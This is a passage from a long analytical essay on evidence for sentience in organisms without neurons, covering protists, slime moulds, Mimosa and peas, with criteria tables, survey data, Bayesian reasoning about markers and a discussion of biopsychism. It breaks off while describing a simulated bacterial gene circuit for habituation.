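| Plants have receptors for glutamate and GABA, which neurons also use | Plants have no network of neuron-like cells, and their GABA receptors are not related to those of animals |
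| Roots grow away from danger | All organisms avoid harm, including bacteria |
| Anaesthetics suppress plant behaviour | They affect all living organisms |
| All living things may need pain to survive | This is speculation |

Of these, the idea that plants relieve their own pain is the most interesting, and Draguhn and colleagues agree that it may deserve experiments. Surgeons once used ethylene as an anaesthetic, so the idea is not absurd. But a substance that numbs humans may not numb the plant that makes it. Nick notes that many plant painkillers, such as the opiates in poppies, act on the animals that eat the plant. Methyl salicylate is a better candidate because it can suppress a plant's own response to wounds. But a plant might need to limit that response to save resources, even if it feels no pain.

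### Does requiring a brain beg the question?

The best case for plant sentience, which does not depend on ether, is that critics assume part of what is in dispute when they say that plants cannot feel because they have no brain. Monica Gagliano, who led the *Mimosa* and pea experiments, told Mongabay that scientists who accept without question that consciousness arises only in brains risk building on a mistaken assumption. Calvo and Trewavas raised the same problem when they called Taiz's argument circular. Feinberg and Mallatt drew up their criteria by studying animals, which can help show which kinds of brain go with consciousness but cannot show that only a brain could produce it.

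The critics' own views about animals strengthen this objection. Some researchers deny that fish feel pain because fish lack a cerebral cortex like that of mammals. Draguhn and colleagues describe the objections to this argument, including that different structures can evolve to do the same job. They also say that octopuses and many arthropods pass behavioural tests for pain, although their brains evolved separately from ours and nobody has located the parts that process harm. If feeling does not require a cortex, or even a vertebrate-like brain, it is reasonable to ask why it should require neurons.

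Draguhn and colleagues summarise their position as "No brain, no pain". They support it with the fact that surgeons may remove organs from brain-dead patients without anaesthesia. This is good evidence that human pain depends on the brain, but it shows much less about other organisms, which might produce pain by some other means.

However, critics have a good argument that doesn't assume feeling requires a brain. Researchers take pain in octopuses seriously because of how octopuses behave, including learning to avoid places where they were hurt. Draguhn and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated this kind of learning in plants. Someone who believes that feelings could arise without neurons also needs to say what in a plant might produce them. It would presumably have to combine information about damage from different parts of the plant, and the one-way signals described so far do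 not seem to do this. New experiments could overturn both points.

It is also unclear what in a plant would have the feeling. Godfrey-Smith, who is sympathetic to the idea of minds very different from ours, describes a plant as partly an individual and partly a community of stems and shoots. Signals between its parts do not by themselves make it one subject, just as two people who talk to each other remain two people. Nick similarly questions whether a plant has a body in the sense that an animal does. A defender of the claim that plants feel could reply that each shoot might have its own feelings, but then evidence that signals cross the whole plant would no longer support the claim.

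Pecere concludes that the evidence may still be balanced between the two sides, and that ethical arguments encourage scientists to take comparisons with plants more seriously. This seems too generous to the defenders. Nobody has proved that feeling requires neurons, but that doesn't make the evidence for feeling in plants as good as the evidence against it. As for the ethical argument, Baluška and Yokawa warn that treating plants as if they had no senses or cognition has serious consequences for forests. Those consequences are not evidence that trees feel, and forests need protection for the sake of the climate whether or not they do.

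### Flexible growth as evidence

In 2023, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo made a more modest case in the journal *Animal Sentience*. They argued that people leave plants out of debates about sentience because they assume plant behaviour is rigid and underestimate plant electrical signalling. They thought the evidence contradicted both views, so they called on researchers to investigate sentience in plants as rigorously as in animals.

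This is a reasonable case for doing experiments. If someone rejects the idea that plants feel only because their behaviour seems automatic, evidence of flexible behaviour removes that reason. But that does not show that flexibility is a sign of feeling.

Birch was replying to this article when he demanded that plants meet the same standard as animals. Much of the flexibility in plants is developmental, and he argues that in animals sentience is a product of development and does not guide it. The bones in a tennis player's racket arm thicken, but no feeling in the bone directs this. A pea plant that grows more root in the richer of two pots is also changing its body to suit its conditions, so by the same standard its growth is not evidence that it feels.

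Defenders could reply that this standard suits animals better than plants. Unlike animals, plants act mostly by growing rather than moving, so a rule that excluded all growth would exclude most of what they do. Nick makes the related point that developmental responses give plant life its timescale. The objection also does not apply to *Mimosa*, whose leaves fold and reopen without growing into a new shape.

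Birch is still right that flexibility alone does not make growth evidence of sentience. Growth might count as evidence if it passed the same tests as an animal's behaviour. The pea maze was an attempt at such a test, because it used the direction of growth to measure learning. Birch contrasts plants with octopuses, in which researchers have clearly demonstrated pain markers originally developed for mammals and have identified parts of the nervous system that could plausibly support sentience.

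The octopus research suggests a better way to use anaesthetics on plants. Experimenters could divide each pea plant's roots between two pots, put a low dose of an anaesthetic in one pot, and wound some of the plants. If only the wounded plants grew more root in the treated pot, a general effect of the drug on growth could not explain the difference. But wounding makes plants put resources into defence instead of growth, and an anaesthetic might reverse this in the roots it reaches. The experimenters would also have to show that wounded plants learned to grow towards a cue for the anaesthetic before the drug had reached their roots.

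## How many markers organisms without neurons satisfy

Birch and colleagues wrote their eight criteria to judge octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The table below applies the same criteria to *Stentor*, *Physarum*, *Mimosa* and the garden pea. It is an independent application, and none of its verdicts come from the 2021 review. The verdicts have these meanings:

- **Met:** well-controlled experiments satisfy the criterion.
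- **Disputed:** an experiment fits the criterion at least partly, but an objection to it remains unresolved.
- **Not met:** the organism lacks something that the criterion requires.
- **Untested:** none of the experiments described so far tested the criterion adequately, though others may have.

| Criterion | *Stentor* | *Physarum* | *Mimosa* | Pea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
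| 2. Integrative brain regions | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Connections between the two | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 4. Responses altered by anaesthetics or analgesics | Untested | Untested | Disputed | Untested |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Untested | Disputed | Disputed | Untested |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 7. Associative learning | Disputed | Untested | Untested | Disputed |
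| 8. Valuing analgesics when injured | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

None of the four organisms clearly meets any criterion. All of them fail the first three, which require a nervous system, and almost half of the verdicts are "untested". The five disputed verdicts have these reasons:

- ***Mimosa*, anaesthetics:** ether and lidocaine stop the leaves from folding when touched, but a light touch does no damage, and the drugs may only block the signal or the movement.
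- ***Physarum*, trade-offs:** it enters harmful light only for much better food, but local responses to food and light could add up to the same choice without a central process.
- ***Mimosa*, trade-offs:** the leaves reopen sooner after a fall when light is scarce, but a shortage of light could speed up reopening without any weighing of danger.
- ***Stentor*, associative learning:** cells contracted more at a weak tap that came before a strong one, but sensitisation could explain the rise.
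- **Pea, associative learning:** most seedlings grew where a fan predicted light, but a larger replication found no such effect, and its control plants did not behave like the original ones.

Experiments have come close to testing some of the untested criteria. Pea tendrils stop moving under ether, but their movement is not a response to harm. Pea roots respond to variation in the nutrient supply, but neither pot in that experiment was harmful. *Physarum* may have learned that a bitter bridge leads to food, but the seventh criterion concerns links between harmful and neutral stimuli, and food is not neutral.

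*Stentor* bends away from an irritant, which may resemble flexible self-protection. Jennings and Dexter's group both aimed the irritant at the cell's mouth, however, so their experiments cannot show whether the cell adjusts its response to where it is irritated.

*Paramecium* would do better than *Stentor* on associative learning. In the 1979 experiment, *Paramecium* cells began to react to a vibration that came before a shock. That result comes closer to "met" than anything in the table, although the experiment's groups were small.

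### From verdicts to a grade

Birch and colleagues graded the evidence of sentience by counting the criteria they had high or very high confidence that an animal met. Three or more made the evidence "substantial", five or more "strong" and seven or more "very strong". An organism without neurons can meet at most five, so the evidence for it cannot reach "very strong". *Mimosa* has two disputed verdicts, the most of any organism considered here. Even if new experiments settled both in its favour, the evidence would fall short of "substantial".

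In an update of the review, Schnell judges that octopuses meet seven of the eight criteria, cuttlefish and squid four, and nautiluses one. A nautilus therefore scores only one more than a pea, but their scores are low for different reasons, which a count of criteria met doesn't show. Researchers have hardly studied nautiluses, and the update does not confidently conclude that any cephalopod fails a criterion, whereas the pea definitely fails three.

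It also leaves out differences of degree. Howard and Symonds (2020), in *Ethical considerations for invertebrates*, asked whether criteria of this kind should be absolute or form a continuum, and how plants and fungi fit them. On a continuum, *Physarum* might partly satisfy the trade-off marker, because its behaviour balances food against light even if no central process compares the two.

### How the wording changes the score

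Whether these organisms meet the fourth criterion depends on how it is worded. *Mimosa* and the pea would meet it if it required only a response to anaesthetics. Taken literally, that wording would even include *Physarum*, which moves away from propofol. None of them would meet a criterion that required anaesthetics to act on a pain pathway, since nobody has identified such a pathway in any of these organisms.

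The actual wording, which lies in between, requires the drug to change the response to an actual or threatened harm in a way "consistent with the hypothesis" that it dulls pain or distress. This is lenient, because a leaf that stops folding is as consistent with a blocked signal as with less pain. Using a familiar painkiller doesn't help much, because lidocaine can also act on potassium channels, calcium channels and a type of glutamate receptor, usually at doses above those doctors use, according to *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation*.

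The seventh criterion requires an organism to link a neutral stimulus with a harmful one, or to learn a new way of avoiding harm. This is stricter than requiring associative learning alone, which *Stentor* and the pea might satisfy. The pea experiment used light, which attracts peas, so even a perfect replication would not satisfy the criterion. The *Stentor* experiment used a strong tap, which makes the cell contract but is not known to damage it. On a strict reading, both verdicts would change from "disputed" to "untested". Habituation does not count towards this criterion, however well experimenters demonstrate it.

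Whether an organism counts as having nociception also depends on the definition. Rethink Priorities used two in its 2019 survey of invertebrates: a loose one, which covers any response to potentially damaging stimuli, and a strict one, which requires nociceptors. All 12 groups of invertebrates in the survey met the loose definition, but for half of them there was no research on whether they met the strict one.

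The next table scores the four organisms on deliberately loose versions of four criteria:

| Loosened criterion | *Stentor* | *Physarum* | *Mimosa* | Pea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to damaging stimuli | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops moving under an anaesthetic | Untested | Untested | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts or avoids harm according to the reward | Untested | Yes | Disputed | Untested |
| Response to a repeated stimulus declines and recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested |
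| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **3** | **2** |

Under this wording, *Physarum* and *Mimosa* meet three criteria, the number that Birch and colleagues required for "substantial" evidence. Lobsters and crayfish received that grade for meeting exactly three. The change in wording alone raises the scores of the slime mould and the plant from zero to three, so a score means little without the exact wording of the criteria.

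### The survey of 53 features

Rethink Priorities looked for 53 features in 18 groups of organisms: 12 groups of invertebrates, plus humans, cows, chickens, plants, protists and prokaryotes (single-celled organisms without a nucleus, such as bacteria). It included the plants, protists and prokaryotes to show how often the features occur in organisms that most people believe are not conscious.

For each feature in each group, the researchers read the existing studies and chose one of six labels. Four of them stood for a rough probability that the group had the feature:

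- **Likely no:** 0–25%
- **Lean no:** 25–50%
- **Lean yes:** 50–75%
- **Likely yes:** 75–100%

"Not observed" meant that related studies might have been expected to reveal the feature but had not. "Unknown" meant that the researchers had found no evidence either way. A few features, such as average lifespan, received a number or comment instead of a label, so the totals below are smaller than 53.

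Rethink Priorities published its results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of features. The middle column combines "likely no", "lean no" and "not observed".

| Group | Present | Absent or unlikely | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protists | 12 (24.5%) | 16 (32.6%) | 21 (42.9%) |
| Prokaryotes | 5 (10.2%) | 23 (46.9%) | 21 (42.9%) |
| Plants | 4 or 5 (10.5%) | 23 (47.9%) | 21 (43.8%) |
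| Moon jellyfish | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) | 32 (64%) |
| Fruit flies | 35 (71.4%) | 4 (8.1%) | 10 (20.4%) |

At least one of the percentages for plants must be wrong because they add up to 102.2%, so the number of markers present is uncertain.

The features credited to protists included moving away from harm, navigating known and unknown areas, sensitisation, habituation and probably classical conditioning, the kind of associative learning that Pavlov's dogs showed. Bacteria were credited with sensitisation and probably habituation. They also follow chemical gradients towards better conditions, and *Escherichia coli* has pressure-sensitive channels that keep the cell from bursting.

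Protists are known to have twice as many of the features as moon jellyfish, although jellyfish have nerve cells and protists do not. This is partly because researchers have studied jellyfish less. The gap is smaller if we count only the features known to be present or absent in each group, of which protists have 43% and jellyfish 33%.

The survey's method probably explains much of the remaining difference. Rethink Priorities credited a whole group with a feature if a single species had it. Moon jellyfish are one genus, whereas protists are a large and varied group. The evidence for opioid-like receptors in protists came from the ciliate *Tetrahymena* and the evidence for spatial memory from slime moulds, while much of the other evidence came from *Paramecium*. The score of 12 therefore combines features from different species, and no single protist need have them all. Plants have a similar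 problem, because the few species that move fast enough to see, such as *Mimosa* and the Venus flytrap, supplied a disproportionate share of the evidence.

Generous definitions also raised the protists' score. A slime mould avoids its own slime trail. The survey counted this as spatial memory because, Schukraft explains, it did not distinguish memory inside the body from memory outside it. He was also unsure whether it makes sense to say that a single-celled organism navigates.

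Rethink Priorities suggests that nobody had studied the unknown features in these groups because researchers thought them very unlikely to be present. This is plausible, and it means that beliefs about which organisms are conscious helped determine which evidence existed. For reasons like these, Rethink Priorities advised against judging a group only by its percentage of features. It also did not weight the features, so moving away from harm counts as much in the totals as using a tool.

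### Simple learning as evidence

Schukraft concluded from the survey that habituation, sensitisation and classical conditioning do not appear to be good evidence of sentience. The case against the other two is much the same as the case against habituation. Sensitisation occurs in *Spirostomum*, another single-celled organism, and classical conditioning often happens in people without their awareness.

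The evidence from humans is particularly useful because it does not depend on assuming that single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium* feel nothing. If people can learn an association without being aware of it, then this kind of learning does not require awareness.

Schukraft considered two other abilities better evidence. The first is contextual learning, in which the meaning of a cue depends on the situation. Honey bees can learn that one odour predicts sugar when they see one colour, and that a different odour predicts it when they see another. The second is a long-lasting change in behaviour that helps an animal avoid harm. He was cautious about the second because nociceptive systems can also undergo lasting changes without conscious experience.

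None of the experiments described so far found contextual learning in an organism without neurons. The survey had separate entries for changes that last more than 24 hours and more than 30 days. *Physarum* cells trained on salt were still less averse to it after a month in storage, but this means they avoided something harmful less, which is the opposite of what the entry describes. *Paramecium* is a better candidate, because trained cells did better than new ones a day after their shocks, but that comparison was very small.

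### Which verdicts would change

Later experiments affect some of the 2019 survey's conclusions. Rethink Priorities wrote that plants probably showed classical conditioning, citing work by Gagliano and colleagues. Markel's failed replication in 2020 would justify a lower estimate, but not a confident "no", because his untrained plants hardly grew towards the last light.

Classical conditioning in protists should keep its rating of "probably", because the 2026 preprint on *Stentor* adds only another disputed case. The evidence for habituation in protists is stronger than it was in 2019, since researchers have now tracked it in individual *Stentor* cells and found signs of a second memory. But protists were already credited with habituation, so their total would not change.

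An experiment from nine years before the survey could change the count of markers for protists. Rethink Priorities credited earthworms with a trade-off because starving worms chose a bright spot with plenty of food over a darker spot with less. In 2010, Latty and Beekman gave slime moulds a very similar choice, and the moulds also entered the light when the food was good enough. The survey's written summary of protists does not mention trade-offs. If the worms' choice counts, the slime moulds' choice should too, unless there is a separate reason to require a nervous system.

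Together, these changes might add one feature to the protists' total and remove one from the plants'. Protists would still have far fewer of the features than fruit flies.

### Markers with no positive report

Of the criteria that do not require a nervous system, only flexible self-protection and valuing analgesics when injured have no positive report in any of the four organisms. As an example of self-protection, shore crabs shook and rubbed a claw that experimenters had injected with formalin, an irritant, and used it much less, according to Rethink Priorities. Nothing comparable appears in the experiments on *Stentor*, *Physarum*, *Mimosa* or peas. *Mimosa* folds its leaves when damaged, but it also folds them when shaken, so folding is not a way of tending a wound.

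It is unclear whether anyone has tested injured cells or plants to see if they seek out painkillers. None of the experiments described so far did. Rethink Priorities found that even in invertebrates, self-administration was the least studied of the drug responses it surveyed.

A lack of reports that organisms without neurons value analgesics when injured would be weak evidence that they cannot. Birch and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ten groups of cephalopods and decapods, and were highly confident of it only for octopuses. They gave all six groups of decapods the lowest rating in their table, "very low confidence", because there was so little evidence. Honey bees had been tested, but injured bees did not show a greater preference than uninjured bees for a solution containing morphine.

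The closest experiment on an organism without neurons is by Kippenberger and colleagues, who offered *Physarum* a fork with propofol in one arm. The slime mould usually took the other arm, but it was uninjured, and the criterion concerns what an organism does when injured. Researchers could repeat the test with cut and uncut plasmodia to see whether the cut ones choose propofol more often. They would also need to run the test with an ordinary repellent, such as quinine, in place of the propofol, because a cut might make a plasmodium less selective in general.

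## What a satisfied marker shows in an organism without neurons

The strongest evidence that a single cell meets one of the eight criteria comes from the 1979 experiment in which *Paramecium* began to react to a vibration that came before a shock. Suppose that a larger experiment with blind scoring confirmed the result. Many people would then argue as follows:

1. *Paramecium* satisfies the marker of associative learning.
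2. *Paramecium* is not sentient.
3. Therefore, satisfying this marker is not sufficient for sentience.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest, because Birch and colleagues never claimed that any of their criteria was sufficient for sentience. A marker can be evidence without being proof, just as a cough is evidence of a cold even though dust also makes people cough. Associative learning would be no evidence at all only if beings without sentience learned by association as often as sentient beings do.

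People can also challenge the second premise, because nobody can check it directly. Someone who trusts the marker more than the premise can argue instead that *Paramecium* may feel something, because associative learning is a good sign of sentience and *Paramecium* learns by association.

### How much a false positive matters

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 kinds of animal, of which 200 are sentient. It compares two markers, each found in 90% of the sentient kinds, one rare among the remaining 800 and one common among them.

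| Non-sentient kinds with the marker | Sentient kinds with it | Chance that a kind with the marker is sentient |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (10%) | 180 | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% |
| 480 (60%) | 180 | 180 ÷ 660 = 27% |

Before anyone looks for the marker, each kind has a 20% chance of being sentient, so finding the common marker raises that chance only slightly. In general, if p is the starting probability, s the share of sentient beings with the marker and n the share of non-sentient beings with it, the new probability is

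p·s ÷ (p·s + (1 − p)·n).

The absence of the common marker can help to rule out sentience, even though many non-sentient kinds have the marker. Only 20 sentient kinds lack it, compared with 320 non-sentient ones, so a kind without it has about a 6% chance of being sentient.

The formula also helps answer the complaint that researchers apply a double standard when they take learning seriously in a crab but not in a cell. Suppose someone gives a crab a 20% chance of being sentient and *Paramecium* a 0.1% chance. If they use the figures for the rarer marker in both cases, finding it raises the estimate to 69% for the crab but only 0.9% for *Paramecium*. They have treated learning as equally strong evidence in both, and the results differ because of the starting estimates, which they still have to defend.

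Enough positive results can raise even a low starting estimate substantially. If *Paramecium* satisfied three independent markers of that strength, its probability of sentience would rise from 0.1% to 42%. With three of the common markers, the probability would rise to only 0.3%. But markers in a single cell are unlikely to be independent. Habituation, sensitisation and conditioning might all depend on the same ion channels, in which case the second and third would add much less evidence than the first.

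### Which non-sentient things to compare

A figure such as 10% or 60% is hard to justify because it depends on what we count. If we count everything that isn't sentient, including rocks and chairs, almost nothing learns by association and the marker looks excellent. If we count individual living things, the figure depends almost entirely on whether bacteria can learn this way, because they outnumber everything else.

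We need the chance that this particular animal would show the marker if it were not sentient, and neither count gives it. A crab that felt nothing would still have a nervous system, predators and good reason to avoid places where it had been injured. The fact that rocks don't learn is irrelevant to whether such a crab would learn.

If a *Paramecium* can learn by association but feels nothing, then associative learning requires neither feeling nor complex machinery, and a crab without feelings could presumably learn this way too. One case is enough to show that such learning is possible, so finding it in ten more species of ciliate would add little. The argument is still inconclusive about crabs, because they might learn by means of feelings even if simpler means exist.

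Closer comparisons are more useful. A rat's severed spinal cord can learn an association, and people can learn one without being aware of it. These cases suggest that the figure for simple conditioning should be well above 10%, whatever we think about cells.

### Discounting the marker

A researcher on the Rethink Priorities survey was surprised to find conditioned learning in almost every group, including single-celled organisms. He recognised that this could be weak evidence that sentience is widespread, but he concluded that the behaviours were not very impressive and largely disregarded them when considering the positive case for sentience. He explained that if even rocks turned out to show a supposed sign of sentience, we could either start to believe that rocks feel or lose confidence in the sign.

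With rocks, the choice is easy. With *Paramecium*, it depends on what someone already believes. Suppose that a doubter gives *Paramecium* a 1% chance of being sentient and a believer gives it 90%. Both think that a sentient cell would have a 90% chance of learning by association. Neither knows whether such learning is easy or hard for a cell without feelings, so they give each possibility a 50% chance. If it is easy, a non-sentient cell has a 50% chance of learning, and if it is hard, a 1% chance. They then see good evidence that *Paramecium* learns:

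| Belief | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium* is sentient | 1% → 3% | 90% → 97% |
| Learning is easy without feelings | 50% → 96% | 50% → 51% |

The doubter, who is already confident that cells do not feel, loses nearly all confidence in the marker, while the believer's view of it hardly changes. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, so the doubter can reasonably discount the marker, but this gives the believer no reason to do the same.

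Discounting a marker could also weaken the case for sentience in animals. If a marker lost all its weight whenever a slime mould or a plant satisfied it, experiments that had nothing to do with crabs could weaken the case for sentience in crabs. Disregarding the marker entirely would also go too far because the doubter's estimate for *Paramecium*, though still low, has more than tripled.

### Counting the marker only alongside a nervous system

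Another option is to count learning as evidence of sentience in a crab but not in a cell, because only the crab has a nervous system. Findings in *Stentor* or *Mimosa* would then not weaken the case for sentience in animals.

Birch's account of what sentience might require offers some support for this approach, because an organism without neurons falls outside all five of the positions he thinks policymakers should take seriously. The narrowest holds that sentience needs brain mechanisms found only in primates. The broadest holds that the midbrain is enough, or another brain structure that does a similar job, such as one in the centre of an insect's brain. Researchers disagree about which position is right, but he thinks they can agree that these are the realistic possibilities.

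However, having neurons is not enough for sentience on any of these positions. The human cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet Birch notes that people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. A rule that only required neurons would also not exclude the severed spinal cord, which is made of nervous tissue and can learn. The rule would have to specify the right kind of nervous system, and researchers do not agree on what that is.

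Biopsychists, like the defenders of plant sentience, object that the rule assumes what it should prove. Reber, Miller and colleagues argue in *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023) that all living cells are conscious. They say they have never seen a coherent defence of the idea that consciousness needs a nervous system, or an account of what neurons do to create it that other cells cannot.

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues reply in *Cell consciousness* (2024) with evidence from the human brain. Injuries to certain regions can alter or abolish consciousness, and electrical stimulation of those regions can produce sensations. They also cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed a Pink Floyd song from recordings of listeners' brain activity. This example is weak, since an engineer could also reconstruct the song from the current in a microphone cable. The evidence from injury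 and stimulation is much better, but like the argument from brain-dead patients, it concerns only beings that have brains.

A softer version of the rule avoids much of this problem. We can give organisms without neurons a lower starting probability of sentience and still count their markers as evidence, as in the comparison between the crab and *Paramecium*. The human evidence justifies a lower probability even if it cannot justify zero. Enough good evidence could then convince us that a cell is sentient, which would be impossible under the strict rule.

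### Asking for a harder version of the behaviour

Researchers can also replace a marker that is too easy to satisfy with a more demanding one. Birch and colleagues did this by excluding habituation and sensitisation from their learning criterion. Ginsburg and Jablonka went further by treating only unlimited associative learning as a sign of consciousness.

*A critical review of plant sentience* (2024) applies this approach to plants. It argues that the debate cannot progress while both sides dispute whether plants behave like sentient organisms, or whether their vascular system works like a nervous system, because neither similarity by itself indicates consciousness.

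Birch proposed in 2022 that researchers look instead for clusters of abilities that consciousness makes easier. Suppose people had to consciously notice a sound to link it with a puff of air half a second later, but could make the link without noticing the sound when there was no gap. Learning across a gap would then be a better marker than learning without one. If several abilities depended on awareness in this way, finding all of them together in another organism would be stronger evidence than finding any one alone.

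Nobody has run such tests on plants, and *A critical review of plant sentience* concludes that there is therefore no evidence for plant sentience. That is slightly too strong, because the existing experiments do provide weak evidence, but they should change anyone's estimate only a little.

Biopsychists could complain that sceptics make the test harder each time a simple organism passes it. The complaint would be justified if sceptics chose the new test only because cells were unlikely to pass. It is much weaker if the test comes from research on humans and researchers choose it before they know which organisms will pass.

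A more serious problem is that harder tests may measure intelligence instead of feeling. Birch warns against treating one as a guide to the other. Suppose that 50% of sentient animals and 2% of non-sentient ones could pass a hard test. If an animal had a 20% chance of being sentient, passing would raise that chance to 86%, but failing would lower it only to 11%. Harder tests are therefore better at supporting a claim of sentience than at refuting one, and failing such a test would not show that a pea plant feels nothing.

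### Holding that every cell is conscious

The remaining option is to accept that organisms such as *Paramecium* are sentient. Reber, Baluška and colleagues do this in their theory of the cellular basis of consciousness. They hold that all living organisms, and only they, are conscious and self-aware and have experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards glucose would feel the sugar as good, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains in its survey of theories of consciousness.

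Reber and colleagues offer three main arguments besides the challenge about neurons. The first is that even bacteria learn, remember, navigate and make decisions. They find it "simply inconceivable" that unthinking genetic mechanisms could produce so many abilities, because each would have had to evolve separately.

They also make an argument from evolution, which they call the "emergentist's dilemma". If birds were the first sentient animals, for instance, then at some point parents that felt nothing must have had offspring that did. They think it more plausible that feeling began with life. They also cite the effects of anaesthetics on plants, and ask why a plant would make anaesthetics if it felt no pain.

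Robinson and colleagues reply that the argument about bacteria confuses cognition with consciousness. Reber and colleagues treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms to avoid disputes over definitions. But if the words mean the same thing, any evidence that a cell processes information is also evidence that it feels, and whether it feels is no longer a separate question. Birch similarly argues against biopsychists in general that, although all living cells respond to some things as attractive and others as harmful, it does not follow that any of this feels good or bad to them.

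Robinson's group also finds no convincing evidence that individual bacteria learn by association. Some bacteria do prepare for one change in their surroundings when they detect another that usually accompanies it, as with changes in oxygen and temperature. But natural selection can produce this response by favouring mutations that link the two reactions, in which case a bacterium would inherit the link rather than learn it.

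Bacteria can also follow a chemical gradient by comparing the present concentration with a recent one. According to Robinson and colleagues, a few chemical reactions explain the whole process, and a fairly simple set of equations describes them. We can therefore explain the bacterium's behaviour without assuming that it feels, which makes the behaviour weak evidence of feeling. Robinson and colleagues go too far when they describe the equations as "leaving no place for consciousness", because people would still feel pain if neuroscientists described every reaction in a human brain with equations.

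Birch criticises how Reber and Baluška used their sources in an earlier paper. They cited only a magazine article to show that bacteria make decisions. The article was about random gene activity in *Escherichia coli*, and its author jokingly suggested that the bacterium has free will. They also cited Jennings, whose work on *Stentor* is much better evidence of flexible behaviour. But *Stentor* is a large, complex cell with a nucleus, and Birch thinks it would be a stretch to draw conclusions about bacteria from it.

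The argument from evolution is stronger, since nobody can yet explain how feeling arose in creatures whose ancestors had none. But Reber and colleagues admit that they face the same problem, because they have to explain how lifeless chemicals became the first sentient cell. They suspect that the answer involves the membrane, the internal skeleton and the exchange of molecules with the outside. Their account moves the puzzle from the first brains to the first cells without solving it. Evolution also regularly produces abilities that earlier organisms lacked, such as flight.

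On anaesthetics, Robinson and colleagues agree with Nick that compounds such as morphine act on the animals that eat the plant. They add that the plant stores these compounds away from its working cells and releases them only when an animal breaks open the tissue. This answers the argument based on those compounds, but not the one based on ethylene, which acts throughout a living plant.

One of their other objections is less convincing. They report the criticism that if every nerve cell were conscious, the brain could not carry out unconscious processes such as reflexes. A biopsychist can reply that the cells might feel something during a reflex even though the person does not. But if cells can have feelings that the whole organism lacks, a *Mimosa* might not be sentient even if every one of its cells were.

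Biopsychism also makes markers much less useful. If every living thing is sentient, a *Stentor* that habituates is no more likely to be sentient than one that does not. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) makes this point about its own proposed tests, saying that if biopsychism were true, passing or failing them would not by itself show anything about consciousness. Biopsychists can still cite learning in cells as support for their general theory if they can show that cells without feelings would be less likely to learn, but Robinson's group has given good reasons to doubt that they can.

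Someone can think that life matters for consciousness without accepting any of this. The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness is a biological feature of brains, as digestion is of stomachs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* treats his view as a weaker position related to biopsychism. On such a view, being alive might be necessary for sentience, but a living *Stentor*, which has no brain, could still lack it.

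### Does Birch take biopsychism seriously?

Accounts of Birch's book differ on whether he treats biopsychism as a reasonable view. According to *The edge of sentience in animals*, a blog post about the book, he argues that it isn't reasonable to give attention to views on which plants or single-celled organisms are sentient. The philosopher Farhan Lakhany writes that Birch includes biopsychism in the "zone of reasonable disagreement".

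Lakhany is right about the zone, but the blog post leaves out an important qualification. Birch uses "biopsychism" to mean only that all living things are sentient, leaving open whether other things could be. He calls it "a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis" and includes it on his map of reasonable positions. But he rejects using it to guide practical decisions, for which he accepts only the five positions that require a brain. He gives the example of a brain-dead organ donor, whose tissues may still be alive. A philosopher may speculate that those tissues feel, but Birch thinks courts are right not to let that prevent a transplant that could save someone's life.

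Lakhany argues that this leaves Birch with a dilemma. Birch wants a framework that guides action without taking sides on what consciousness is. If he counts every reasonable view, all living things become candidates for sentience and the framework can't guide action. If he counts only views with scientific support, it can, but he has taken sides against biopsychists, who think the evidence he requires is irrelevant.

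Birch replies that biopsychists can accept his framework as long as they recognise that their view is speculative. He also accepts that deciding when evidence is strong enough to act on involves a value judgement. His reply will satisfy biopsychists who hope for better evidence, but not those who believe that being alive is already enough evidence of sentience. Lakhany is therefore right that the framework is not completely neutral, although any framework that gives guidance has to exclude some views.

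The other half of the dilemma is less persuasive. Under Birch's definition, a system is a sentience candidate only if we also know enough about it to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Even someone convinced that *Stentor* feels would struggle to say whether tapping its dish, feeding it or letting it divide made its life better or worse. The framework could therefore exclude *Stentor* without deciding whether biopsychism is true.

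### Probability, degree and moral status

Some ethicists have suggested a compromise for plants, which assumes that sentience comes in degrees and that more sentient beings matter more morally. If plants had a very faint form of sentience, they would matter a little, and we would have some reason not to destroy them needlessly. Animals' interests would normally come first, even when a few animals were weighed against many plants, although a whole forest might matter more than one pig.

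The experiments do not show that plants are slightly sentient, although this is a coherent view of what would follow if they were. People can easily confuse a low probability of sentience with a low degree of it. If there is a 1% chance that a pea plant suffers as a pig does, there is a 99% chance that it feels nothing, and better evidence could settle the matter. If a pea plant certainly has a hundredth of a pig's feelings, then every pea plant has feelings, and the only question is how much weight to give them.

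Markers are evidence about how likely an organism is to be sentient. If new experiments showed that *Mimosa* met two of the eight criteria, we would have more reason to think it might be sentient, but no reason to think it was a quarter as sentient as a rat, which meets all eight.

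## The same markers in simple artificial systems

People disagree about whether a *Stentor* feels anything, but hardly anyone thinks a simple electronic circuit does. Even biopsychists exclude it, because it is not alive. So if a circuit satisfies a marker, both sceptics and biopsychists have to count that as a false positive.

### Gene circuits for habituation and sensitisation

*Engineering Basal Cognition* presents circuits of genes designed for the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The researchers simulated the circuits but did not build them. The one for habituation has four parts:

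- **Input:** a small signalling molecule that an experimenter adds in pulses.
- **Receptor:** a protein that binds the input and then switches on two genes.
- **Memory:** a protein called LacI, which the first gene makes.
- **Output:** a fluorescent protein, which the second gene makes. Its brightness is the response, and LacI holds this gene back.

The cell breaks down the receptor and the output quickly, but in the simulation LacI lasts about a hundred times longer. Each pulse therefore leaves some LacI behind, and the next pulse produces less light. If I is the amount of LacI, the output gene works at this fraction of its full rate:

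1 ÷ (1 + I²)

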